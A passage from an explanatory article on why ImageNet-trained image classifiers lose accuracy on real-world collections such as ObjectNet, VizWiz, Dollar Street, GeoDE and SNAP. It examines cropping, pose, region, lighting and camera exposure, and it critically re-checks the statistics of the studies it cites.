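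In a pilot study, seven people scored about 95%, but naming the objects in the scene, as they had to do, is easier than the networks' task. Someone who listed a towel, a soap dispenser and a mug would presumably have been right, whereas top-1 accuracy allows only one answer. The pictures that people consistently got wrong mostly showed an unusual example of the class or a viewpoint that hid the object's shape.

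Barbu and colleagues then made one exception to their own licence to test how quickly a network could adapt. They retrained only ResNet-152's last layer, which turns features into class scores.

| ObjectNet pictures per class used for training | Top-1, 113 shared classes | Top-1, all 313 classes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29% | – |
| 8 | 39% | 23% |
| 16 | 45% | 28% |
| 64 | 50% | 31% |

Training on eight ObjectNet pictures per class raised accuracy by 10 points, compared with an average gain of about 37 points in an earlier survey of 11 other datasets. If ObjectNet were hard only because of some quirk in its pictures, the network should have learned that quirk from a few examples. The ObjectNet paper concludes that the difficulty comes from the random rooms, poses and viewpoints.

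The comparison is uneven because the survey's gains seem to start from a single training picture per class, where accuracy is usually low and has plenty of room to rise, while ResNet-152 had already seen about a thousand ImageNet pictures of most of the shared classes. The column for all 313 classes is fairer in this respect, because most of them were new to the network. Accuracy there is still poor, at 23% after eight pictures, though 313 classes are a lot to choose from. Retraining only the last layer also leaves the features unchanged, so the test doesn't measure how well a network would do if all its layers were retrained on pictures like these.

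### Do the room, pose and viewpoint explain the drop?

Barbu and colleagues supported their conclusion by breaking down ResNet-152's accuracy by condition. The gap between the best and worst conditions was 15 points for background, 20 for rotation and 15 for viewpoint. They add that accuracy returns to nearly its ImageNet level if one keeps only the better conditions. NeurIPS accepted the paper, and in the published reviews (NeurIPS, 2019) one reviewer singled out this breakdown for praise.

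To calculate the gaps, they ranked the four rooms from highest to lowest accuracy within each class, then averaged across classes by rank: all the top-ranked rooms together, all the second-ranked rooms together, and so on. The top-ranked room might be the kitchen for mugs and the bedroom for pillows. This method captures effects that differ between classes, which a plain average over all kitchens would hide. But it can also produce gaps when rooms make no difference, because some room will come first in every class by chance.

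Suppose a classifier has a 29% chance of recognising a mug in any picture, whatever the room, and there are 41 mug pictures per room. It might get 9 right in the bedroom, 11 in the kitchen, 12 in the living room and 15 in the washroom. Its accuracy would then be 22% in the worst room and 37% in the best, a 15-point gap due to chance alone. Another class will do best in a different room, but ranking the rooms separately for each class puts both classes' best results in the same column, so averaging across classes doesn't remove the gap.

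How large a gap should luck produce on average? The estimate below is a back-of-envelope calculation and not a published result. It assumes that the room has no effect, that the pictures are independent of each other, and that each class has the same number of pictures in each room. The shared classes have 18,574 pictures, or about 164 per class and n = 41 per class and room. With an accuracy of p = 0.29, the standard error of the accuracy in one room is

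s = √( p(1 − p) / n ) = √( 0.29 × 0.71 / 41 ) ≈ 7.1 points

The highest and lowest of four random draws from a bell curve are on average 2.06 standard deviations apart, so with a standard deviation of 7.1 points, chance alone would produce a gap of about 14.6 points. This assumes that every class has an accuracy of 29%. Class accuracies actually range from under 5% to 80%, and those near 0 or 100% vary less by chance. If the class accuracies have a standard deviation of about 20 points, the expected gap falls to about 13 points. If workers sent in several pictures of the same mug, there are fewer independent pictures than the total, which raises the expected gap.

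So luck could produce a gap of 13 to 15 points for background, and Barbu and colleagues reported 15. Independent sources of variation add as squares, so the rooms themselves still account for a gap of roughly √(15² − 13²), or 7 points, if luck accounts for 13 points, and √(15² − 14.6²), or 3 points, if it accounts for 14.6.

Chance explains less of the gap between viewpoints. With three viewpoints, there are about 55 pictures per class for each, so chance alone would produce a gap of only 9 or 10 points, which leaves a real gap of 11 or 12. The same calculation doesn't work for rotation. Spreading a class's 164 pictures over 50 rotations leaves about three for each, so by chance the best rotation would often score 100% and the worst 0%. The reported 20-point gap presumably comes from a coarser grouping of rotations, and how much of it is due to chance depends on how coarse that grouping was.

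The claim that good conditions restore accuracy has the same weakness if it relies on the best of the 12 combinations of room and viewpoint for each class. Each combination has about 14 pictures, so chance alone would put the highest-scoring one about 17 to 20 points above the class average. That would raise ResNet-152's accuracy from 29% to nearly 50%.

Barbu and colleagues don't report plain averages, such as accuracy on all kitchen pictures and on all washroom pictures. Each room has about 4,600 pictures of the shared classes, so chance would separate the best and worst rooms by only about 1.4 points, and a real difference of 5 points would be obvious. To catch effects that differ between classes as well, one could split each class's pictures in half, use one half to pick the best and worst rooms, and measure the gap on the other half, since chance differences in the first half wouldn't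 carry over. This would take little work because every ObjectNet picture comes with its assigned room, rotation and viewpoint.

None of this affects the 40-to-45-point drop, which was measured on thousands of pictures and involves no ranking. It is still unclear how much of the drop each condition causes, and experiments that change only the pose or the background of a picture are better suited to measuring that.

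### Cropping to the object

A simpler explanation is that the classifier was given the whole picture, which in ObjectNet may show several things, while the label names only one. Borji (2020), in *ObjectNet Dataset*, drew a box around the labelled object in all 18,574 pictures of the shared classes and ran six networks on the whole pictures and on the boxes alone. Accuracy was 20 to 30 percentage points higher on the boxes. For bananas it rose from 26.88% to 70.3%.

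It is less clear how much of the original drop cropping explains, because Borji's networks scored lower on whole pictures than those of Barbu and colleagues. Their code wasn't available at the time, and he suspected that the two projects had prepared the images differently. His scores on cropped pictures were only 10 to 15 points higher than the published scores. If cropping instead added 30 points to the published scores, ObjectNet scores would still be at least 15 points below ImageNet scores. Cropping might therefore account for between about a quarter and two thirds of the drop. Borji kept the analysis in a revised version, *Contemplating real-world object classification* (2021), and in both versions he agrees that the networks do badly on ObjectNet.

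The gain of 20 to 30 points from cropping combines the effects of changing the object's size, position and surroundings. The mug on the bathroom floor filled a little over 2% of the square that the network received. In a crop it fills most of the square, sits in the middle even if it was near the edge of the original, and no longer shares the image with a toilet that the network might label instead. Removing the surroundings does not always help by itself. In *Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses* (2022), replacing the background with plain grey made most models worse and only the strongest ones better.

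Borji also compared cropped ObjectNet pictures with uncropped ImageNet pictures. The object fills about a third of an average ImageNet picture, so cropping would probably have raised the ImageNet scores too. If both sets were cropped, the gap could be larger than 15 points.

An object detector, a program that draws boxes around objects and names them, might automatically crop the pictures in a photo library too large to crop by hand. Borji (2022), in *Complementary datasets to COCO for object detection*, tested two detectors trained on COCO, a collection of scenes with boxes around the objects. One detector's average precision fell from 51.2 on COCO to 23.9 on 5,875 ObjectNet pictures from 29 shared categories, and the other's fell from 49.1 to 20.3. The labels may explain part of this fall. Each ObjectNet picture had a box for only one object, so a detector could lose points for correctly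 finding an object from another labelled category in the same picture.

While drawing the boxes in 2020, Borji noted what made pictures difficult. A fan looks different when spinning, hands covered much of a sock and a shovel, dim light hid a printer, and one pet food container was recognisable only from the writing on it. He could hardly make out some objects himself. He also found wrong labels, including a "pillow" and a "skirt", and easily confused classes, such as bath towels and bed sheets. He gives no counts, so it is hard to know how far label errors lower the scores.

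### How long people need to look

If people also find some ObjectNet pictures difficult, the set may be harder than ImageNet for any viewer. Mayo, Cummings and colleagues (2023) tested this in *How hard are computer vision datasets?* by measuring how briefly someone can see a picture and still name the object. The group includes Barbu and other creators of ObjectNet.

They took 2,500 pictures from each set, spread over the same 50 classes, and cropped each one to the object. A participant looked at a cross for half a second, then saw a picture for 17, 50, 100, 150 or 250 milliseconds, or for 10 seconds. A scrambled version of the picture followed immediately, to interrupt visual processing of the original. The participant then picked one of 50 class names, with no time limit. Seven people saw each picture at each duration. A picture's minimum viewing time is the shortest duration at which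 most of them got it right. For example, if four of seven people recognised a picture of a mug at 50 milliseconds, but only two did at 17, its minimum viewing time is 50 milliseconds.

After removing faulty pictures, Mayo and colleagues had 200,382 answers on 4,771 pictures. The ImageNet and ObjectNet pictures had very similar spreads of difficulty, and most pictures in each set were easy. People were about equally accurate on both sets. In a smaller laboratory version with 12 participants and 200 pictures, accuracy was close to 100% after 10 seconds of viewing.

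Networks behaved quite differently from people. Mayo and colleagues fine-tuned ResNet-152 on ImageNet pictures of the 50 classes and tested it on the same crops people had seen.

| Viewing time people needed | ResNet-152 on ImageNet | ResNet-152 on ObjectNet | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 ms | 93.8% | 85.5% | 8.3 |
| 50 ms | 96.4% | 83.8% | 12.6 |
| 100 ms | 93.7% | 68.7% | 25.0 |
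| 150 ms | 86.8% | 60.4% | 26.4 |
| 250 ms | 78.5% | 46.0% | 32.5 |
| 10 s | 72.7% | 30.7% | 42.0 |

The network's accuracy drops by 8 points from ImageNet to ObjectNet on pictures that people recognise almost instantly, and by 42 points on those that take people longer than a quarter of a second. Difficulty for people can't explain the whole gap between the datasets, since the two columns compare pictures that people found about equally hard. Clutter can't explain it either, since the crops removed most of it from both sets.

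A larger network reduces the loss in accuracy from ImageNet to ObjectNet mainly on easy pictures. ResNet-18 loses 18.3 points at a viewing time of 17 milliseconds (the easiest pictures) and 28.4 points at 10 seconds (the hardest). ResNet-152 loses less than half as much as ResNet-18 on the easiest pictures but more on the hardest, because it gains 24 points on hard ImageNet pictures and only 10 on hard ObjectNet ones. Most of the model families in the study had a similar problem. The main exception was CLIP, which learned from web pictures paired with text.

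The way Mayo and colleagues selected the pictures weakens the finding about people. They used every ImageNet validation picture for the 50 classes, but only those ObjectNet pictures in which the object was centred and clear after cropping. That would make ObjectNet look easier for people than it is. It doesn't explain the network's poor results, because the network was given the same hand-picked crops and still did much worse on them.

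Pictures that are slow to recognise seem to have more awkward lighting, more partly hidden objects and more unusual examples of their class, but it is hard to say what makes them slow. Mayo and colleagues found no correlation between viewing times and existing human annotations of ImageNet pictures, which cover 16 properties such as pose and lighting.

### How far ObjectNet resembles a photo library

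ObjectNet contains only indoor objects that a person can pick up and turn. It has no pets, people, beds or parked cars, which probably make up a good part of the photos on most phones. The instructions also did not specify lighting or equipment. Both vary from home to home, but the pictures are not labelled for either, so researchers cannot use ObjectNet to separate the effect of dim lighting from that of a cheap camera.

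ObjectNet's pictures are in some ways easier to classify than ordinary snapshots. Barbu and colleagues describe the objects as mostly centred and rarely hidden, and many of the backgrounds as fairly tidy. Borji thought the backgrounds were more cluttered than ImageNet's, but did not measure this. ObjectNet therefore barely covers partly hidden objects, such as a mug half under a towel. In *Growing ObjectNet*, Mayo, Lu and colleagues (2022) planned a new version that would include them. In their early experiments, models had adapted fairly easily to artificial obstructions but not to real ones.

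ObjectNet's poses make it harder than a personal photo library. The system chose rotations evenly from all directions, while people mostly photograph mugs standing up. As with ImageNet-A, accuracy on hard pictures affects overall accuracy only in proportion to how common those pictures are. Suppose, for illustration, that 80% of a person's pictures show objects in ordinary poses and places, where a network is right 70% of the time, and the other 20% are as hard as ObjectNet, where it is right 29% of the time. Its overall accuracy is then 0.8 × 70 + 0.2 × 29, or about 62%. ObjectNet provides an accuracy figure for the unusual poses, but the share of each kind of picture has to be measured in photographs that people took without instructions.

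## Photographs people took for their own purposes

Blind people took the pictures in VizWiz-Classification with their phones and sent them to remote helpers to find out what was in them. Akbarian Bafghi and Gurari (2023), in *A New Dataset Based on Images Taken by Blind People*, labelled 8,900 of these pictures with 200 ImageNet classes and tested 100 classifiers on them. The classifiers' top-1 accuracy was on average 35.9 percentage points lower than on ImageNet.

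The researchers started from 39,189 pictures, each with five captions, and searched the captions for the names of ImageNet classes. They dropped ambiguous names ("boxer" can be a dog or an athlete) and classes that most people can't tell apart, such as breeds of dog. They kept a picture only if at least two of its captions named one of the remaining classes. Three paid workers then ticked every listed object they could see, and a label counted if two of them agreed.

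Fewer than a quarter of the pictures were kept. Some of the others showed things with no ImageNet class, and some were presumably too poor for two people to name the same object. So the 35.9-point drop applies to pictures that have a correct ImageNet label and that sighted people can recognise. A classifier would probably do worse on everything these people photographed.

The scoring was lenient, because an answer counted as correct if it matched any of a picture's labels, and about 36% of the pictures have more than one. But the ImageNet scores cover all 1,000 classes, while the scores on these pictures cover only 200, mostly household things. More than half of the pictures show at least one of just ten classes. Some of the drop may come from this difference in classes.

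| Classifier | ImageNet | VizWiz, all | VizWiz, "clean" | VizWiz, flawed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOLO-D5 | 87.0% | 57.2% | 59.7% | 51.8% |
| ViT-Large, first trained on a larger part of ImageNet | 87.1% | 53.4% | 56.2% | 46.8% |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 47.5% | 51.3% | 43.3% |
| EfficientNet-B7 | 84.3% | 45.0% | 49.9% | 39.1% |
| ResNet-50 | 76.1% | 42.9% | 47.7% | 37.1% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 76.5% | 34.2% | 38.4% | 27.4% |

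ImageNet accuracy predicts accuracy on VizWiz less well than it did on ImageNetV2. In Akbarian Bafghi and Gurari's full results, ResNet-152 beats EfficientNet-B7 on VizWiz despite an ImageNet score 6 points lower, and ResNet-50 and EfficientNet-B0 are almost level on ImageNet but nearly 9 points apart on VizWiz. The network with the smallest drop, 15.7 points, was trained on out-of-focus pictures, but it scored only 31.9% on ImageNet. The 60 models that used a technique meant to improve robustness were on average only 0.1 points above the line relating the two scores, compared with 3.7 points for the ten models trained on more data.

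### Blur, framing and poor light

Blind photographers can't check the screen and retake a picture, so these pictures have more flaws than most sighted people's would. Five workers checked each of 7,147 of the pictures for flaws, and a flaw counted if at least two of them reported it. Bad framing affected 53% of these pictures and blur affected 35%.

Flaws in the pictures explain only part of the drop. Accuracy was 41.9 points lower than on ImageNet for flawed pictures, and still 31.6 points lower for those counted as clean. The two groups overlap because workers could disagree about a picture, for example when two saw no flaw and two others saw bad framing. The 3,949 "clean" pictures and 5,193 flawed ones add up to 1,995 more than the total, so at least that many were in both groups. A strictly clean group would probably have scored somewhat higher.

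Flaws also occur together, since a badly framed picture may be blurred as well. Massiceti, Longden and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining CLIP's performance disparities on data from blind/low vision users*, tried to separate their effects. They tested 25 versions of CLIP, which labels a picture by comparing it with class names in text and needs no labelled examples. Besides VizWiz-Classification they used ORBIT, a set of 3,822 phone videos that 67 blind and low-vision people made of their own belongings. They then fitted a logistic regression, which in simplified form is

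ln( p / (1 − p) ) = a + b₁ · blur + b₂ · framing + b₃ · rotation + …

Here p is the probability that CLIP labels the picture correctly, and each flaw is coded as 1 if present and 0 if not. The fitted values of b measure how much each flaw matters when the other recorded flaws stay the same. Massiceti and colleagues converted these values into average changes in accuracy.

| Flaw | Share of VizWiz pictures with flaw data | 100 ImageNet classifiers, flawed against clean pictures | CLIP on VizWiz, adjusted | CLIP on ORBIT, adjusted |
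|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too dark | 4% | −5.3 points | −8 (either lighting flaw) | −23 (either lighting flaw) |
| Too bright | 4% | −11.1 | as above | as above |
| Blur | 35% | −6.0 | −1 | −11 |
| Bad framing | 53% | −7.5 | negative | positive |
| Rotated view | 16% | −14.6 | −8 | −9 |
| Object obscured | 2% | −17.5 | −14 | −9 |

The figures for the rarer flaws are unreliable. With 287 dark pictures, the 95% margin of error on one classifier's accuracy is nearly 6 points either way, so a drop of 5.3 points could be due to chance. Averaging over 100 classifiers helps little, because they were all tested on the same 287 pictures. The result for rotated views is more reliable because it is based on 1,112 pictures.

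Oddly, bad framing seems to help recognition on ORBIT. Massiceti and colleagues attribute this to people holding the phone close to the object at first and then moving back. The early frames cut off part of the object but show it large, so it is easy to recognise. The regression didn't include distance, so the effect of distance appeared as an effect of framing. The lighting figure of 23 points could have a similar problem if the people with dim rooms also happened to own objects that are hard for CLIP to recognise. The regression also treats pictures as independent, although frames from one video share an object, a room and a lamp, so its results look more certain than they are.

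### Objects that few web pictures show

Across both sets, CLIP's accuracy was 15 points lower than on two collections of web pictures, COCO and Open Images, when it chose from the same number of labels. The gap ranged from 6.7 points for the best version to 22.8 for the worst. CLIP learned from a far larger web collection instead of ImageNet's labels, but the problem remained in 2023.

One cause is the kind of object photographed. Massiceti and colleagues sorted ORBIT's 486 objects into 431 ordinary ones, such as keys, and 55 that assist blind people, such as guide canes and Braille displays. CLIP had to pick the right name from 20, and the 19 wrong names were always ordinary objects, so it never had to distinguish one assistive device from another.

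| Kind of object | Filmed alone | Filmed among other things |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.9% | 50.9% |
| Disability objects | 41.8% | 25.8% |
| Of these, objects only blind or low-vision people use | 36.5% | 22.6% |

Names of disability objects appeared 16 to 17 times less often than names of ordinary objects in the captions of three large training collections. When Massiceti and colleagues gave CLIP five example pictures of each object instead of its name, the accuracy gap between ordinary and disability objects shrank to 2 percentage points for objects filmed alone. The gap was still nearly 15 points for objects filmed among clutter, and using 40 examples didn't help further.

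CLIP was also 7 points more accurate when the label gave an object's colour ("yellow mug") than when it gave the material ("plastic cup"), although blind people often describe their things by touch.

### Homes across the world

Stoves may vary more in appearance from kitchen to kitchen than mugs do. DeVries, Misra and colleagues (2019), in *Does Object Recognition Work for Everyone?*, tested six systems on Dollar Street, a collection of photographs from 264 homes in 54 countries that also gives each household's income. The photographs show people's own belongings, but a team of photographers, rather than the residents, took most of them.

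Five of the systems were commercial services, tested as of February 2019, and the sixth was a ResNet-101 trained on a public image collection from Tencent. None was trained purely on ImageNet. Annotators judged whether any of a system's first five answers matched the label. Accuracy was about 10 percentage points lower on photographs from households with incomes under $50 a month than on those from households with incomes over $3,500, and at least 15 points lower on photographs from Somalia or Burkina Faso than on those from the United States.

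Poorer households are also concentrated in certain countries, so DeVries and colleagues repeated the test on 2,221 pictures from India alone. Accuracy still rose with income, which suggests that differences between countries don't fully explain the accuracy gap.

They suggest that the objects and their surroundings differ, for example when a toothbrush is in a home without a bathroom. ImageNet has few pictures from Africa, India, China and South-East Asia, and its makers started from English words. Searching Flickr for "wedding" in Hindi returns pictures that look quite different from those returned by the same search in English.

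Some Dollar Street labels describe what an object is for. A pot that keeps food cool can be labelled "refrigerator", so a system that predicts "pot" may be marked wrong. *Culture Affordance Atlas* (2025) addresses this by adding the object's ordinary name to each picture, so that a straw mat labelled "bed" is also labelled "straw mat".

Ramaswamy, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *GeoDE*, gave up some realism for more control. They paid over 4,500 people in six regions to photograph 40 kinds of object, which produced 61,940 pictures. They told participants to take well-lit, sharp pictures with the object unobstructed and filling at least a quarter of the frame.

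They tested CLIP and a classifier whose last layer they had trained on ImageNet pictures of 38 matching classes.

| Region | Last layer trained on ImageNet | CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Europe | 69.9% | 85.8% |
| West Asia | 69.4% | 84.0% |
| Americas | 68.6% | 84.4% |
| South-East Asia | 67.3% | 81.9% |
| East Asia | 63.3% | 79.9% |
| Africa | 62.7% | 78.7% |

Accuracy on a single class can differ widely between regions. CLIP recognised 95% of stoves in the Americas and 67% in East Asia, where the range of stoves is different. As with ObjectNet's rooms, one region would score lowest by chance even if region had no effect, so Ramaswamy and colleagues split each class's pictures into six random groups 500 times for comparison. They found that accuracy on 31 of the 40 classes varied more between real regions than chance would explain. Under a stricter test that corrects for checking 40 classes at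 once, 21 still did.

The objects and their surroundings are the more likely cause of the 7-point gap between Europe and Africa, though phones may differ between regions too. Bad light and careless framing are unlikely to explain much of the gap, because photographers in every region were told to avoid them.

### Whether progress on ImageNet narrowed the gap

Richards, Kirichenko and colleagues (2023), in *Does Progress On Object Recognition Benchmarks Improve Real-World Generalization?*, compared 98 models, from early convolutional networks to large versions of CLIP. Each extra point of accuracy on ImageNet came with a gain of 1.18 points on ImageNetV2 and 1.46 on ObjectNet, but only 0.53 on Dollar Street.

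Better models didn't narrow the regional gap either. On Dollar Street, ResNets were on average 14.5 points more accurate on pictures from Europe than on those from Africa, and the difference was 17 points for the best CLIP model. The gap more than tripled from the weakest models to the strongest. On GeoDE, the gap was 5 points for ResNets and 6.5 for the best CLIP model, with no clear trend as ImageNet accuracy rose.

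The labels may account for part of the widening. To score ImageNet classifiers on Dollar Street, Richards and colleagues used an existing list that pairs each Dollar Street label with one ImageNet class. It pairs "roof" with "tile roof", "doing dishes" with "dishwasher" and "cups/mugs/glasses" with "cup", so a classifier that answers "coffee mug" for a photo of a coffee mug is marked wrong. For a thatched roof or dishes in a bucket, the only answer scored as correct is false. Poorer homes presumably have more of both, so even a perfect classifier would show a gap. The CLIP models used Dollar Street's own labels, so their results are hard to compare with those of the ResNets.

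When Richards and colleagues retrained the last layer of a vision transformer on Dollar Street pictures, its accuracy on other Dollar Street pictures rose from 23% to 77%, and the accuracy gap between regions fell from 17 points to 5. Much of the improvement could come from the network learning what Dollar Street's labels mean. But the retrained network also did better on GeoDE, where accuracy rose from 65% to 77% and the gap fell from 4.9 points to 1.6, so it probably learned something about the objects too.

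A gap in percentage points can also grow just because accuracy started very low. Suppose a weak classifier gets 8% of European pictures right and 2% of African ones, a gap of 6 points. If both accuracies then rise by the same amount on the probit scale, the scale on which ImageNet models fall along a line, the classifier will get about 13% of the African pictures right when it reaches 32% on the European ones. The gap will have slightly more than tripled, to about 19 points, although the African pictures are no harder relative to the European ones than before.

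In their 2026 preprint, Mahbub and Biswas tested 27 ImageNet models on 1,600 Dollar Street pictures and compared accuracy between rich and poor households. Models with higher STAMP scores tended to be more accurate for both groups, but they also had larger income gaps in percentage points (a rank correlation of 0.75). Relative to accuracy, the gap may have shrunk slightly as STAMP scores rose, but the correlation of −0.38 was just short of statistical significance with 27 models.

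### Several differences in one picture

These collections can show things that ObjectNet can't, such as how often real pictures are blurred or which objects people need to identify. But their pictures differ in several ways at once, which makes it harder to tell what caused an error. DeVries and colleagues print a Dollar Street picture of soap in a Nepalese home that all six systems labelled as food, with answers including cheese, bread and spam. For soap in a British home, the answers included "sink" and "soap dispenser". The soap, the room and the light may all differ between the two pictures, and so may how well the label fits, since the list that Richards and colleagues used pairs hand soap with "soap dispenser".

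Suppose every bar of soap in a collection was photographed in a dim room and every soap dispenser in a bright one, and a classifier gets 40% of the bars and 70% of the dispensers right. The 30-point gap could come from the light, the type of soap, or both. More pictures of the same kind wouldn't show which, but pictures of bars in bright rooms would, because 70% accuracy on those would point to the light and 40% to the type of soap.

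Researchers can find some of these in-between pictures in real collections. For *Pinpointing Why Object Recognition Performance Degrades Across Income Levels and Geographies* (2023), annotators compared about 14,000 Dollar Street pictures with three typical pictures of the same class and recorded how each differed in pose, size, style and whether something hid the object. Comparing pictures this way helps only with differences that someone recorded, and nobody had recorded the distance to the object in ORBIT.

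## Experiments that change only the lighting or the camera settings

Researchers can separate the effect of the light from that of the object or the room by photographing the same objects with a fixed camera and changing only the lamps or the camera's settings. *SNAP* (Kotseruba and Tsotsos, 2025) did this with 100 arrangements of everyday objects. The best classifiers handled modest exposure errors well, but all of them lost accuracy when pictures were much too dark or too bright.

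### How a camera sets exposure

Exposure determines how bright a photograph comes out, and three camera settings control it:

- The aperture is the opening in the lens. Its size is given as an F-number, and a larger number means a smaller opening.
- The shutter speed is how long the sensor collects light.
- The ISO value is how strongly the camera amplifies the sensor's signal.

Photographers measure exposure in stops, and each stop doubles or halves the brightness. For an F-number N and a shutter time of t seconds, the exposure value is

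EV = log₂(N² / t) − log₂(ISO / 100)

At f/8, 1/60 s and ISO 100, the EV is log₂(64 × 60), or 11.9. At f/8, 1/125 s and ISO 200, it is log₂(64 × 125) − 1, or 12.0. The two pictures are almost equally bright because the camera collects about half as much light at the second setting but amplifies it twice as much. The second picture has slightly more noise (random speckle) but less blur if something moves.

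The right EV depends on the light in the room. Kotseruba and Tsotsos used an EV of 11 as the best exposure under their bright lamps and 5 under their dim ones. At f/8 and ISO 100, an EV of 5 requires a two-second exposure, which would blur a hand-held picture. Raising the ISO to 6,400 cuts the exposure time to about 1/30 s but adds noise.

### The same objects at hundreds of settings

Each of the 100 arrangements in SNAP has two to five objects of one kind, such as five different water bottles, on a table covered with grey cloth. The ten kinds are backpacks, ties, water bottles, cups, laptops, computer mice, remote controls, keyboards, mobile phones and comic books. Kotseruba and Tsotsos kept the poses ordinary and the clutter low. They photographed every arrangement at 1,000 lux, roughly the light of an overcast day, and at 10 lux, roughly twilight. At each light level they used 18 shutter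 speeds, seven ISO values and five apertures. They discarded pictures that were more than 95% pure black or pure white, which left 37,558.

They then tested 23 classifiers. Only two were as accurate on average across all the pictures as they were on ImageNet, and the others lost between 10 and 50%. Those two were versions of CLIP that had not been fine-tuned on ImageNet, so every ImageNet-trained classifier lost accuracy.

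These averages include many pictures that a phone on its automatic setting would rarely take. Accuracy was highest within two stops of the best exposure, where eight of the ten best models matched or beat their ImageNet scores. Two stops is a large error, since it makes a picture four times too bright or too dark. But SNAP's plain scenes with ten kinds of object should be easier to classify than ImageNet's pictures, which cover 1,000 classes, so models that matched their ImageNet scores may still have lost some accuracy.

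Outside that range, accuracy fell further when pictures were too dark than when they were too bright. One plausible reason is that too much light first wipes out detail in the pale parts of a picture, while too little reduces the whole picture to a few dark, noisy shades.

Large models trained on a lot of data were the least affected. A convolutional network trained on two billion web pictures and then fine-tuned on ImageNet was right more than 70% of the time even when pictures were nearly black (five stops too dark) or nearly white (eight stops too bright). Kotseruba and Tsotsos point out that its web pictures covered a wider range of exposures than most collections, but the network is also very large, so we can't tell from this comparison how much each factor helped.

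### Different answers for nearly identical pictures

Many combinations of camera settings give the same brightness, so SNAP also has groups of pictures that look almost the same. For each group, Kotseruba and Tsotsos divided the standard deviation of a model's scores by their average. They call the share of groups where this ratio exceeds 1 the model's parameter sensitivity. This sensitivity was over 20% for some classifiers and nearly 10% even for the five best.

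If each answer scores 1 or 0 and the model gets a share p of a group right, the ratio is

√(p(1 − p)) / p = √((1 − p) / p)

This ratio is greater than 1 only when p, the share of pictures the model gets right, is below one half. For example, in a group of ten nearly identical pictures of a cup, a model that gets three right has a ratio of 1.5 and counts as sensitive. A model that gets seven right has a ratio of 0.65 and doesn't, although its answers are just as mixed. The share of groups with inconsistent answers is therefore probably higher than reported.

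The pictures in a group differ slightly, however. A high ISO adds noise, and a wide aperture blurs anything in front of or behind the point of focus. Groups can also include pictures from both lighting levels. The measure shows that small differences can change an answer, but not which difference changed it.

SNAP doesn't cover camera shake, because the camera stood on a tripod. It also can't show how a yellowish bathroom lamp affects recognition, because the researchers set the colour balance manually for each light level.

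### How people did on the dark pictures

Kotseruba and Tsotsos also tested 43 people on 8,600 of the pictures. They compared the people with 13 vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, but not with the 23 classifiers. Each picture appeared for 200 milliseconds, followed by a mask. The person then either named the kind of object or counted the objects.

People's accuracy over both tasks peaked at 89% on well-exposed pictures, compared with 77 to 80% for the three best models. Much of that lead must come from counting, because four models beat people's best score of 98.3% when the task was to choose the kind of object from a list.

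On pictures more than three stops too dark, people did no better than chance, while the models lost less accuracy. A program reads the numbers stored for each pixel, so it can use differences in brightness too faint to notice on a screen. A classifier may therefore still recognise objects in a photograph that looks too dark to its owner. On overexposed pictures, people did better than nearly all the models, so a washed-out photograph that its owner finds easy may be hard for a classifier.

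### Old phones and missing metadata

Some of the errors in SNAP were unrelated to exposure. Many models trained or fine-tuned on ImageNet recognised fewer than 30% of the mobile phones and often labelled them as iPods. Kotseruba and Tsotsos trace this to the age of ImageNet's pictures, most of which date from before 2009. Its phone class mostly shows flip phones and phones with keyboards, while many pictures in its iPod class show a device with a large screen that looks more like a modern phone. Only CLIP models without ImageNet fine-tuning recognised the phones reliably.

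Phones are one of SNAP's ten kinds of object, so a model that recognised only 30% of them instead of 90% would lose about 6 points of overall accuracy, whatever the lighting. Better light wouldn't correct those errors, but newer training pictures might.

Kotseruba and Tsotsos collected the metadata that cameras store with each photograph to find out which exposures classifiers had learned from. In 13 datasets used to train vision models, most pictures with metadata came from well-lit places, and 72% were taken with some form of automatic exposure. A few settings dominated in ImageNet.

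However, only 59,700 of ImageNet's 1.6 million pictures, or 3.8%, had metadata giving the aperture, shutter speed and ISO. The other 96% may differ, since websites often remove metadata and may remove it more from some kinds of picture than from others. The training pictures also may not have caused the peak in accuracy at good exposures, because well-exposed pictures contain more detail and people's accuracy peaked there too.

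SNAP used a single Canon camera, so it can't show whether the device matters. In *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025) tested whether networks retain information about the camera. They blacked out the central 95% of each photograph to hide the subject, then tried to predict the camera's maker from the network's features. With nine makers, guessing would be right 11% of the time. Accuracy was above 20% for CLIP and all the similar models, but below 20% for some ImageNet-trained networks. Information about the camera can therefore remain in the features, though this test alone doesn't show that it changes the label a classifier gives an object.

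### Photographs of screens and prints

Photographing real objects at hundreds of settings is slow, and each arrangement in SNAP took 40 to 60 minutes per light level. In *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution*, Baek, Park and colleagues (2024) covered more classes by photographing 2,000 ImageNet pictures from 200 classes, displayed on a large screen in a dark room. Their collection, ImageNet-ES, has 202,000 photographs taken with two ceiling lamps on or off, using automatic exposure and up to 64 manual settings.

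| Model | Original pictures | Automatic exposure | Average of 27 manual settings | Best manual setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 86.3% | 32.2% | 50.2% | 80.1% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 88.1% | 51.4% | 58.1% | 83.8% |
| SwinV2-B | 92.0% | 60.1% | 65.6% | 89.0% |
| OpenCLIP-h, trained on web pictures and text | 94.7% | 79.1% | 77.6% | 94.7% |

When Baek and colleagues photographed images on a screen, ResNet-50 did 18 points worse with automatic exposure than with an average manual setting. They conclude that automatic exposure suits human viewers better than classifiers. But in SNAP, which used real objects, accuracy peaked close to the automatic setting. The screen may explain the difference, because a bright screen in a dark room can cause a camera's light meter to give a wrong reading. The screen also gives off its own light, so turning the lamps on or off changed accuracy by only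 2.4 to 4.4 points with automatic exposure.

In a follow-up, *Adaptive Camera Sensor for Vision Models*, Baek, Han and colleagues (2025) printed 1,000 ImageNet pictures on plastic banners and photographed them in six lighting conditions. They also introduced Lens, a method that chooses the camera setting to suit the classifier. It photographs a scene at several settings, runs the classifier on each photo and keeps the one whose top label has the highest probability.

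If the classifier labels a bright picture of a mug "toilet seat" with confidence 0.31 and a darker one "coffee mug" with confidence 0.52, Lens keeps the darker one. It would make the wrong choice if the classifier were more confident in "toilet seat", and Baek and colleagues acknowledge that overconfident models are a weakness of the method.

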